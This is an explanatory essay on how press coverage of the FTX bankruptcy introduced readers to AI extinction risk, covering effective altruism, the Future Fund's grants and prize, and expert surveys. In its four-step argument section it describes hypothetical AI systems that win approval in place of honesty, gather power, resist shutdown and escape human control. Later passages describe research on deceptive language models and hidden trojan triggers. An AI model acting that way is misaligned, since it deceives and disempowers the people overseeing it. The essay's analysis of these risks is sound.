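# FTX coverage as the general public's first exposure to AI existential risk

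## FTX, effective altruism and the argument that AI could end humanity

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, belonged to a philanthropic movement called effective altruism and had paid for projects meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from destroying humanity. Reporters who covered the bankruptcy therefore had to explain to general readers, some of whom had never heard of this fear, what it was and why a crypto billionaire had spent money on it.

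FTX, last valued at about $32 billion, was an exchange where customers traded and stored cryptocurrencies. *What Happened at FTX and What Does It Mean for Crypto?* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) dates the loss of confidence to 2 November, when the trade publication CoinDesk reported on the books of Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had also founded. Nearly 40% of Alameda's assets were FTT, a token that FTX itself issued. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its FTT, and customers withdrew some $5 billion from FTX that day. Binance offered to rescue FTX but backed out, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The shortfall in FTX's accounts came from fraud. According to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Bankman-Fried had told customers that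 their deposits were safe while he moved billions of dollars from those deposits to Alameda and spent the money on investments, real estate and political contributions. A jury convicted him in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. He has since petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that FTX always held enough assets to repay its customers, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026).

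### From effective altruism to longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. An AFP explainer, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in October 2026, traces it to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that if a passer-by ought to ruin his clothes to save a drowning child, as most people agree, then people ought also to give up comforts to save the lives of strangers abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two financial professionals founded GiveWell to measure how much good particular charities do, and two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. Some members chose well-paid jobs so they could give more away, a practice known as "earning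 to give". Bankman-Fried said this was why he went into finance.

Poverty and the treatment of farmed animals are still two of the movement's main causes. It became interested in human extinction through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that most people who will ever live may not have been born yet, and they treat distance in time much as Singer treated distance in space. To decide what to do, they calculate expected value by multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability.

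An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes. A donor can pay for a health programme that is certain to save 100,000 people, or spend the same sum on work that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive today, so if the donor counts only them, the second option saves

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives in expectation,

and the health programme is clearly better. Now suppose that humanity, if it survives, will go on for a hundred thousand years with ten billion new people in each century. That makes ten trillion future people. If their existence counts as much as the survival of people now alive, the same small cut in risk is worth

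10,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000,000 lives in expectation,

which is a hundred times what the health programme achieves. Nothing about the donor's project has changed between the two lines except whose lives go into the sum.

One weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how many people will live in the future or can measure whether a grant has lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, one in a billion or not at all. Some philosophers also deny that failing to bring a person into existence is a loss comparable to a death. A longtermist can reply that the two options would still be equal if the future population in the example were a hundred times smaller.

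Longtermists apply this reasoning to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. AI is only one possible cause, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and a longtermist can think that AI deserves little of the money.

### The Future Fund and its reason for caring about AI

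Bankman-Fried's money reached longtermist projects mainly through the Future Fund, a grant-making body that opened in February 2022 as part of his FTX Foundation. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that its purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects and that it would spend at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, in its first year. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also senior figures at FTX and Alameda, added their own money. Nick Beckstead ran the fund. MacAskill, who had helped to found effective altruism and was the best-known advocate of longtermism, was on its small team and advised on how to spend FTX's money. His roles partly explain why reporters later treated effective altruism, longtermism and FTX as one story.

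The launch post listed the safe development of artificial intelligence first among the fund's interests, before biological catastrophes, better institutions, economic growth and relations between great powers. When a reader asked about the order, Beckstead and colleagues said that it was not a ranking and that they disagreed among themselves about what the ranking should be. By September 2022 the fund's position was firmer. In a post announcing a prize competition, Beckstead wrote that the fund considered AI "the development most likely to dramatically alter the trajectory of humanity this century" and that it was therefore one of the top funding priorities.

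The same post described two new dangers. AI systems might escape human control, or a small group with the best systems might use them to seize lasting power over everyone else. The post also mentioned problems that AI was already causing, such as algorithmic bias. In 2022, work on harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination and surveillance, was usually called AI ethics. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and in the coverage of FTX the term mostly meant preventing extinction or loss of control.

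For the competition, Beckstead published his own probabilities and promised $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved them far enough in either direction, rising to $1.5 million for the largest shifts. He thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and he wanted to find out before the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. A panel of independent forecasters was to check the judging. Entries were due by 23 December, but the whole team resigned on 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Beckstead later added a note to the competition post saying the prizes would very likely go unpaid.

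### The argument about AI

The fund's description of losing control compresses a longer argument into a sentence. Spelled out, it has four steps.

1. Developers build AI systems that can do nearly everything people can do. Beckstead defined the threshold, which he called artificial general intelligence or AGI, by its price: for any job that a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, the management of companies included. Systems might then go on improving until they reach superintelligence, an ability far above the human level in nearly every intellectual task.
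2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from ours. Developers do not write a modern system's goals out line by line. They train it until its behaviour looks right, and behaviour can look right for the wrong reason. A system that learns from people's approval, for instance, may learn to win approval where its developers wanted it to be honest.
3. Systems with such goals gather power. Money, computing capacity and protection against shutdown are useful for almost any goal, so a system does not have to hate anyone in order to want them.
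4. People fail to stop it. By then the systems are better than their overseers at planning and persuasion, and much of the economy runs on them. Humans lose all or most of their influence over the future, and in the worst case they die out.

The conclusion requires every step, so it can be no more probable than the least probable one. People who have thought about the argument disagree about which steps hold. One critic expects that AGI is a century off. Another accepts that it is close but expects engineers to notice and correct bad goals in testing, or doubts that a system trained to do office work would come to seek power. Beckstead relied on an analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that assigns a probability to each premise, and said he would revise his view if shown that those probabilities should be much higher or lower.

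His own figures were modest compared with the headlines that followed. He put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20% and by 2100 at 60%. If AGI came by 2070, he saw a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because it could not control the technology. He gave no figure for AGI by 2070, but it must lie between the other two, so his overall probability for this catastrophe was between 3% (15% of 20%) and 9% (15% of 60%). He said these numbers were the odds at which he would be willing to bet and were not based on detailed, well-tested models.

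None of the four steps involves future generations. Longtermism affects how much one should care about the conclusion, but it is often unnecessary even for that, because extinction would also kill the people now alive. In the example of the donor, the health programme saved 100,000 people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 80,000 would save as many living people in expectation. If the risk were 3%, the bottom of Beckstead's range, a project that removed a thousandth of it would lower it by about one in 33,000 and save 240,000 living people in expectation. If only half of the catastrophes he had in mind involved extinction, the figure would be 120,000, still more than the health programme saved.

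So a person with no interest in the year 100,000 can consistently want governments to spend heavily on AI safety, if they think the risk is measured in percentage points and that money can reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would have to count the trillions of future people to reach the same conclusion. These two people disagree mostly about the four steps and very little about moral philosophy. That was easy to miss in November 2022, when many readers encountered the danger as one item on a list of longtermist concerns. Rejecting longtermism removes one reason to care about an AI catastrophe but doesn't make the catastrophe less likely.

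### What "first exposure" can mean

The claim that FTX introduced the public to AI existential risk means different things depending on what counts as being new to the subject.

Exposure to AI existential risk can mean three things. The first is meeting the idea that AI could end humanity, as anybody who has seen *The Terminator* has. The second is meeting some version of the four-step argument, enough to see why a sober person might believe the conclusion without picturing robots with guns. The third is learning about the people and organisations behind the warning, including effective altruists, some of them philosophers and programmers, as well as research groups and donors.

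Beckstead's post contained a short version of the argument, but it appeared on a discussion site for effective altruists, most of whom already knew it. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, wrote for the much wider readership of the business magazine Fortune three days after the bankruptcy. He mentioned the idea in part of one sentence, at the end of a list of speculative catastrophes, without explaining the argument for it. Nearly all of the article was about the people and organizations involved, their grants and their embarrassment, so a reader new to the subject would have learned a good deal about who feared AI but almost nothing about their reasons.

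Three views of how such coverage affected public opinion are worth testing. The first is that people took a sound warning less seriously because a man who had funded work on it committed fraud, although his crimes were no evidence about AI. The second is that the doubt was deserved, because the scandal revealed real flaws in the judgement and reasoning of the people who gave the warning. The third is that the public hardly noticed and formed its opinion of AI from other sources.

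The second view had supporters immediately. The entry *FTX collapse* on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, recorded the suspicion that expected-value reasoning and the commitment to earn money to give away had encouraged Bankman-Fried to take risks or break the law. Kahn reported that MacAskill rejected this, arguing that anyone who had deceived customers had abandoned the principles of effective altruism.

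These views are hard to test because several events happened close together. ChatGPT appeared nineteen days after the bankruptcy, and within seven months of the bankruptcy, two widely reported public letters about the danger of AI, signed by scientists and company heads, had reached the same newspaper readers. A shift in opinion between the autumn of 2022 and the summer of 2023 could have come from any of these events.

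- August 2022: MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism for general readers that includes a chapter's worth of concern about advanced AI.
- 11 November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which gives millions of people their first conversation with a capable AI system.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, publishes an open letter that asks laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
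- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.

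## How the first explainers presented AI risk

Kahn's first article on the bankruptcy devoted part of one sentence to AI. Over the next month, other writers gave it anything from a clause to a whole article, and most of them wrote much more about the people who feared AI than about why they feared it.

The table below compares nine articles from eight publications, dated from mid-November to 12 December 2022, that explained Bankman-Fried's philanthropy or its links with AI to outsiders. The articles are not a random sample, and all nine discuss effective altruism at some length. The set excludes ordinary reports on the missing customer money, as well as television and radio, so it probably overstates how much a typical follower of the FTX story heard about AI.

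Two of the nine articles are almost entirely about AI. Kahn (2022) published one of them, *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, a day after his first article on the subject. The New York Times published the other, *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* (2022), at the start of December, and The Seattle Times reprinted it. *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (Tiku, 2022), in the Washington Post, covers effective altruism as a whole and has one section on AI.

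The other six mention AI only in passing. They are The Economist's *What Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall means for effective altruism* (2022); an essay by Edward Ongweso Jr in Vice; two pieces in The New Republic, one concentrating on climate change and the other, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*, about inequality; Torres's *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"* (2022) in Salon; and Dylan Matthews's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) in Vox.

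| Article | Space given to AI | Reason given for the danger | Whose view of the danger | What AI risk is set against | Words that set the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, Fortune, 15 November | Nearly all | A hint: systems must do what people want | The author's own | Racist and sexist software | "running amok" |
| Tiku, Washington Post, 17 November | One section | One sentence: human-level AI could slip out of control | Two theorists in paraphrase; Elon Musk | Malaria nets, air pollution | "Skynet" |
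| The Economist, 17 November | One sentence | None | Longtermists in general | Global development | "rogue" |
| Vice, November | Two brief mentions | None | Oxford philosophers | Saving people alive today | "alarmist" |
| The New Republic on climate, November | One sentence | None | A careers website | Climate change | "dangerous nonsense" |
| The New Republic on inequality, November | One sentence | None | Effective altruists in general | Economic inequality | "Matrix-like" |
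| Torres, Salon, 20 November | One clause | None | Nobody's | Poverty, climate change | "techno-utopian" |
| The Seattle Times, from the New York Times, about 1 December | Nearly all | AI may cause harm if people build it carelessly | Effective altruists, against unnamed "AI experts" | Little | "quixotic", "doomsday" |
| Vox, 12 December | Brief mentions | None specific to AI | The author's own | Pandemics, climate change | "very reasonable" |

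Tiku came closest to stating a reason. She wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, worried that once AI became as smart as humans, things could quickly spin out of control. That covers the first and last steps of the four-step argument. It leaves out the two steps a doubtful reader most needs, which explain why a system would have goals its developers did not intend and why it would gather power.

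This coverage rarely included researchers who build or study AI, and Kahn, Tiku, Torres and The Economist's writer quoted none of them on whether the danger was real. Tiku interviewed Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked on AI and existential risk at Oxford, but quoted her on the movement's desire for power. The Times quoted Andrew Burt, a lawyer who specialises in the risks of AI, on the connection between AI and crypto.

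### AI safety and AI ethics in Fortune

Kahn was writing in Eye on AI, Fortune's newsletter about artificial intelligence. Its subscribers already followed the subject, so few of them can have been new to the idea that AI could be dangerous. Many may not have known the vocabulary, however, and he began with that. "AI safety" sounds like something nobody could oppose, he wrote, and a newcomer might expect it to include preventing software from being racist or from helping someone commit genocide. He explained that researchers call those problems AI ethics and use "safety" only for preventing extinction.

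Kahn then told readers that the AI safety and AI ethics camps were on bad terms, and that race and gender had become part of the quarrel. Most prominent safety researchers were white men, while AI ethics had more women and people of colour. Kahn thought the split was a mistake. He argued that research into keeping AI from being racist should help at least somewhat with keeping it from killing everyone, since both aim to get a system to do what we want and not do what we don't want.

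This is the closest he came to the second step of the argument. He didn't explain why such a fault might become more serious as systems grow more capable, or why a system might resist correction. A subscriber could learn from the article what AI safety meant and who its main donors were, but not why anyone thought the research was necessary.

The same newsletter included a measurement of the kind of harm that AI ethics researchers worry about, but nothing comparable for the harm that AI safety researchers worry about. Kahn summarised an experiment in which researchers from Stanford, Columbia, the University of Washington and Bocconi University asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures of various kinds of people. "A terrorist" always came out looking Middle Eastern and "an emotional person" always came out female. White men probably made up 56% of the training images labelled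 "software developer", but they made up 99% of the pictures that the program produced for that phrase.

Part of this imbalance was unavoidable, because nobody can run an experiment on a system that doesn't exist. But some safety research concerned existing systems. Among the Future Fund's grants, Kahn mentioned money pledged for prizes at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for ways to spot dangerous behaviour emerging in neural networks. He didn't explain what such behaviour looks like, which left his readers without a concrete example to judge.

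He concluded that civilisation-threatening AI was probably not imminent, and said he would hate to see AI safety take all the money and leave none for AI ethics. But he would also hate to be wrong and find that such an AI existed and nobody had thought about how to avoid catastrophe.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, took a much harder line in Wired on 30 November. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) argued that effective altruism was driving AI research into a race to produce harmful systems in the name of safety. Gebru also complained that writers scrutinising the movement over the crypto scandal had paid less attention to its role in AI. She had an interest in making that complaint, but the table supports it. Wired readers therefore got an early account of AI safety from someone in the field who was warning against it.

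### Skynet, killer robots and a $1.5 million prize

Tiku called her section on the movement's changing priorities "From bed nets to Skynet", after the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The New Republic described effective altruists as fretting about "Matrix-like" dangers, and the Guardian opened its article, around 20 November, with killer robots. These references only work on readers who know the films, so the writers must have assumed that the basic idea of AI turning on its makers was familiar. The news was that educated adults were spending fortunes to prevent it, and the film references made that easier to laugh at.

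The Guardian went beyond killer robots and quoted the Future Fund's own reasoning, taken from the prize of up to $1.5 million described in the previous section. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) had offered sceptics as much as alarmists, though a sum like that next to killer robots could easily give the impression that a crypto billionaire was paying people to write frightening essays. The full $1.5 million was for anyone who could move the fund's 15% estimate below 3% or above 75%, and a move to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000. The best critique of the fund's position would earn $200,000, even if it left the numbers roughly where they were.

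The arrangement was still open to doubt because the fund judged its own contest. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might wonder whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. If the fund rejected an entry that the outside forecasters thought deserved one of the largest prizes, the forecasters could recommend it for an award of $200,000 or more. The entrant might still get much less than the full prize.

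An entrant could win the top prize without showing that AI was harmless. Replacing 15% with 3%, while keeping the fund's estimates of when AGI would arrive, lowers the overall probability of catastrophe from between 3% and 9% to between 0.6% and 1.8%. The fund could have paid a sceptic the full $1.5 million and still treated AI as a serious danger. After the prize lapsed, Open Philanthropy, the movement's other large funder, announced a successor on much the same questions, with $225,000 for six winners.

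### Superintelligence as part of an ideology

Ongweso's long essay in Vice is about longtermism, its institutions in Oxford and its appeal to rich people. He mentioned "superintelligent AI" as an example of a risk that could cause human extinction, and he introduced Bostrom's book as "a seminal alarmist text" about artificial intelligences that outpace our thinking ability. That definition of superintelligence is fine, but Ongweso called the book alarmist without reporting what Bostrom argued, so readers couldn't tell whether the alarm was justified.

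Ongweso mainly objected to reasoning about future people. On his account, a longtermist who can either save millions of people today or shave percentage points off an existential risk must choose the second, for the sake of trillions who might live later. This is a poor example for his purpose, because if the risk is extinction, lowering it by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Anyone who believed those numbers would have a strong reason to choose the second option even without counting the trillions. Ongweso didn't discuss the more important question of whether anybody can lower the risk by a percentage point.

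AI is almost absent from Torres's long attack on longtermism in Salon. Superintelligent computers appear once, as something the ideology motivates people to create. A reader of Fortune would have had nearly the opposite impression, of a movement that wanted to protect humanity from such machines. Both impressions were partly true. Kahn reported that effective altruism had encouraged people to develop AGI as well as to make it safe, and that Anthropic, the AI company in which Bankman-Fried had invested, was trying to do both. Torres didn't mention the effort to make AGI safe.

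Torres and Tiku also gave "existential risk" an unusual emphasis. Torres defined it as essentially anything that would prevent a glorious future of space colonies and trillions of digital people. Tiku put what she called an asterisk on "existential", because for Bostrom it covered anything that stood in the way of a techno-utopia. Bostrom's definition does include the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but most people would care mainly about the case in which everybody dies. A newcomer who learned the term from either article could reasonably have concluded that people who feared AI were mostly worried on behalf of digital people.

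Matthews separated longtermism from the case for preventing human extinction. He wrote in Vox that nobody needs "the moral math of longtermism" to think extinction is bad, and that the causes Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy supported under that name were overwhelmingly attempts to stop specific threats that could kill billions. He blamed the confusion on philosophers, who he said had presented ordinary disaster prevention in terms of colonising the galaxy because their profession rewards surprising conclusions. This explains well why AI risk sounded so odd in November 2022, but it gives no reason to think AI is dangerous, and Matthews acknowledged that the factual assumptions behind the spending were open to dispute.

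Once writers had found a short phrase for AI risk, others reused it. The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* summarized other publications' coverage. It took its definition of longtermism from Ongweso and quoted The Economist on "the risk to humanity posed by rogue artificial intelligence". The Economist's article of 17 November has almost the same wording. Someone who read all three pieces would have learned nothing more about the idea from the second or third.

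### Malaria nets and climate change

Several writers judged the money spent on AI by what else it could have bought. This is a fair test, which effective altruists themselves insist on, but the result depends heavily on which figures the writers compare.

Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had given $728.8 million to global health and development, nearly three times the $255.8 million it had given to reducing risks from advanced AI. *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, from the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics, compares the $80 million that the same funder gave for AI risk in 2021 with $30 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. AI is the larger recipient only in the second comparison, but both can be accurate because Tiku compared whole fields over the funder's history, while the Georgetown piece compares a whole field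 with one charity in one year. Tiku also compared AI with the $4.9 million that went to South Asian air quality, which makes the AI spending look extravagant, as the Georgetown comparison does.

Effective altruism's priorities had changed. The Economist reported that nearly all effective-altruist spending went to global development in 2015, whereas nearly 40% went to existential risks in 2022. That 40% also covered pandemics and nuclear war, so only part of it went to AI.

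The comparison with malaria is most persuasive when it is about certainty rather than money. Malaria killed 627,000 people in 2020, as the Georgetown piece points out, while the effects of future AI are unknown. A cautious donor may well prefer to fund bed nets for that reason. Whether that preference is right depends on how probable an AI catastrophe is and how much a grant can reduce that probability. The Future Fund had published probabilities, but neither Tiku nor The Economist's writer reported any estimate.

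The New Republic contrasted AI risk with climate change. Its writer found that 80,000 Hours, a careers site for effective altruists, ranked AI first among the world's most pressing problems and climate change seventh. She quoted the site's estimates that the direct risk of extinction from warming was something like one in a million and the indirect risk something like one in 10,000, and added a mocking "Numbers!" According to the site, people could probably survive even 13 degrees of warming by moving to cooler regions and installing air conditioning. Her only explanation of the risk from AI was that it might one day carry out a plan to kill or enslave everyone.

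Readers knew roughly why climate change ranked low but had no idea why AI ranked high. Without an explanation of AI's rank, the ranking looks like indifference to climate change. Some readers would have rejected the ranking even with that explanation, reasonably arguing that a disaster can deserve first place without threatening to kill everyone.

### The claim that doomsday was far off

The New York Times published the longest treatment of AI for general readers in this set. Its reporters described what the researchers with FTX money did, including work on how language models might spread disinformation or behave in unexpected ways. They also called Bankman-Fried's effort "quiet and quixotic". The line under the headline read that he and his colleagues had spent more than $530 million to battle "what they saw as the dangers" of AI. The reporters explained in the article that at least $500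 million of that had bought a stake in Anthropic, a company that builds AI systems. But many people read only headlines, and *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an item in an AI newsletter, repeated the total as money given or promised to more than 70 AI-related organisations.

According to the article, as The Seattle Times printed it, AI experts agree that any doomsday is "a long way off" and may never come, while effective altruists think the world should prepare anyway. This sentence mattered more than any other for how readers would judge the danger, but it cites no survey. It also treats experts and effective altruists as separate groups, although the next paragraph reports that many effective altruists had worked in leading AI laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

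The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, published by Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace in the summer of 2022, polled people with papers at two major machine-learning conferences. The 738 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by around 2060. Most people would consider that a long way off, so the Times was roughly right about the middle of the range of forecasts.

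The claim that experts agreed was wrong. The median survey respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the survey's example. About half gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero. Respondents did not agree on whether doomsday was distant or near. The exact shares should be treated with caution, because only about one in six of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Still, if the profession had really agreed, only a very strange pattern of non-response could have produced such a spread.

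The Future Fund's forecast was also closer to the Times's sentence than a reader would have guessed. It put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, which leaves an 80% chance that AGI comes later or never. Beckstead wrote that he couldn't rule out AGI even within five to ten years, but that he had seen no argument for such an early date that moved him much. He and a typical machine-learning researcher could have agreed that AGI was probably decades away. If they disagreed, it was about how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that would probably come late or not at all.

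Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023, with 2,778 respondents from a wider range of conferences. The even-odds date was now 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022, while the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is the obvious candidate to explain the earlier date. Within a year of December 2022, expert opinion supported only a much weaker version of the Times's sentence.

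### Newsrooms that had taken Bankman-Fried's money

Bankman-Fried had also given money to journalists. On the day of the bankruptcy, Schleifer (2022) reported in *The S.B.F. Pandemic*, for the online publication Puck, that billions of dollars expected by lobbyists, scientists, newsrooms and others had vanished. He listed ProPublica, Vox, the Intercept, Semafor, the Law and Justice Journalism Project and a podcast as media recipients, and Reason reproduced the list. Of these, only Vox has an article in the table.

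According to Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022), a reprinted Washington Post report, ProPublica had received $1.6 million of a promised $5 million and the Intercept $500,000 of a promised $4 million. Vox had received $200,000 in August and spent $14,000 of it. Semafor, a news start-up, had sold Bankman-Fried a stake. Its co-founder Justin Smith defended the deal in a memo to staff on 2 December but didn't disclose its value, which Nieman Lab later reported as roughly $10 million.

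The others were more open with their readers. ProPublica had announced its grant in February, as Axios' *Scoop* (2022) noted when the newsroom gave up the grant on 20 December. In November 2023, ProPublica reported that it had agreed to return the money to the FTX estate. The Intercept disclosed its grant in later articles about Bankman-Fried's political connections, as even The Daily Wire, a conservative site that attacked these grants, acknowledged. Vox put a notice in its FTX coverage, and the Sherbrooke Record quoted the notice in a story from Fox News. Matthews discussed the grant near the top of his article and told readers that he was an effective altruist.

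None of these grants was reported to be for coverage of AI. ProPublica's and the Intercept's were for work on pandemics and biosecurity, and Vox's was for a project on climate change, global poverty and other problems. The grants came from a family foundation called Building a Stronger Future, but Ongweso wrote in Vice that Vox's section had been partly funded by the Future Fund, which had made AI a top priority. His account would mean that people who wanted the public to worry about AI had been paying for news coverage.

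Matthews nevertheless wrote the most sympathetic of the nine articles, and his section had taken Bankman-Fried's money. Readers had reason to give his judgement less weight, but they should also consider that the section published an interview damaging to Bankman-Fried. In direct messages, he told Kelsey Piper, one of its writers, that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. Tiku, Ongweso, The Economist and The New Republic all used her interview as evidence against him.

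## What FTX paid for in AI safety and what became of it

Bankman-Fried's grants to newsrooms came to a few million dollars. His spending on AI was far larger. Of the $530 million that the New York Times counted in the article that The Seattle Times reprinted, at least $500 million bought the shares in Anthropic. The split was therefore roughly

$500 million ÷ $530 million = 94% for shares in one company,

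$30 million ÷ $530 million = 6% for everyone else.

The 70 or so other recipients, including academic laboratories, think tanks and individual researchers, got, or at least expected, an average of a little over $400,000 each, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic got.

Whether the $500 million counts as spending on AI safety depends on one's view of Anthropic. FTX supplied about 86% of the $580 million that Anthropic announced in April 2022. The company said it was raising money for safety research, which it did by building its own language models, and these can cost tens of millions of dollars each. People who think safety researchers need to work on the most capable systems can count all of FTX's money, while those who agree with Gebru that such companies speed up a harmful race would count none of it and put FTX's spending on AI safety at about $30 million.

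### Adding up the Future Fund

The $30 million is the Future Fund's share of the total. Published figures for everything the fund gave, to AI and other causes, range from $100 million to more than $190 million, mostly because they date from different times.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The fund expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, which would bring the total to $157 million, very close to the $160 million it had promised by the beginning of September, according to The Seattle Times. In November, Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* gave a total of over $190 million. It offered no breakdown, but another $30 million in two months would have been no faster than the fund's pace in the spring.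 EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry gives the low figure of around $100 million, based on the grants listed on the fund's website. The fund called these its "public" grants, so the list was probably incomplete.

These totals also mix money paid with money promised. Some recipients had only part of their grant when FTX failed, and others had nothing.

In June, 76 of the 262 grants went to AI, more than to any other field, but they made up only $20 million of the $132 million, or 15%. Projects to build up effective altruism received $34 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million. By September, AI's share of the money the fund had promised had risen to about 19%.

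People other than Bankman-Fried and the fund's staff chose 60 of the 76 AI grants. Under a scheme called regranting, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and it normally approved their choices after a check that took no more than 72 hours. Beckstead and colleagues wanted to find projects that a small staff would never hear about, and thought the scheme was working. Across all fields, 119 of the fund's 262 grants were below $50,000, and these small grants averaged about $17,000.

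### What the grants were for

The table lists some of the fund's AI grants, which together make up about two-fifths of the $30 million.

| Recipient or project | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2 million | The discussion site LessWrong, conferences and offices |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Mathematical research on alignment, for him, his students and collaborators |
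| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Research on giving future AI systems goals that fit human interests |
| Sergey Levine, University of California, Berkeley | $600,000 | Whether language models could learn to deceive and persuade |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| Gabriel Recchia, University of Cambridge | $380,000 | Language models that point out flaws in other models' arguments |
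| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | A new round of a survey of AI researchers |
| Inverse scaling prize | $250,000 | Finding tasks at which larger language models do worse |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Finding hidden behaviour in neural networks |
| Robustness prizes at a computer-vision conference | $30,000 | Three awards for research on systems that resist deliberate attempts to fool them |

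The New York Times reported that nearly $6 million went to three projects on large language models but didn't name them. The grants to Ought, Berkeley and Cambridge fit the description and add up to $5.98 million, so these are probably the three.

Much of this work concerned the second step of the argument about AI, the danger of unintended goals. Ought's project is an example. A developer can reward an AI research assistant for good final answers or check each step it takes to reach them. Rewarding only answers is simpler, but the system may learn a bad method that produces convincing results. Checking the steps catches more of these cases, and it may still be possible when a task is too long or difficult for a person to judge from its result. Recchia worked on the same problem. He wanted to find out whether non-experts would judge an answer more accurately if a second language model criticised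 it first.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS conference, dealt with faults that ordinary testing can miss. A network with a "trojan" behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then behaves differently. Contestants had to identify these networks without knowing the trigger. The contest would have given Kahn's readers in Fortune the concrete example they lacked, without involving killer robots or superintelligence. But it wouldn't have shown them that a system can acquire such behaviour without anyone planting it, as the argument about AI risk requires.

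The AI total depends on how grants like Lightcone's are classified. Its $2 million supported both LessWrong, which has published arguments about AI destroying humanity for many years, and offices for effective altruist organisations. The New York Times counted the whole grant as related to AI, but a stricter count could leave some of it out.

The grant to AI Impacts matters because this research group ran the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. By June 2022, the fund had agreed to pay for a new round of the group's 2016 survey, and it went out that summer, so FTX money probably paid for at least some of it. The funder had a view about AI and may have hoped that experts shared it, which is a reason to check the wording of the questions and who chose to answer. The funding doesn't explain why the respondents disagreed so widely.

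The fund also paid to explain its ideas to outsiders. It put $900,000 into prizes for blog posts that would encourage a broader public conversation about effective altruism and longtermism. Smaller grants included $400,000 for animated videos on rationality and effective altruism, $50,000 for a meeting between television writers and experts on existential risk, and $40,000 for two competitions to write better public material on existential risk from AI. The fund was therefore already working to introduce the public to the subject when news of the bankruptcy did so in a different way. The AI competitions received the least money of the four, which suggests that persuading the public about AI was a minor part of the fund's plans.

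### The Center for AI Safety

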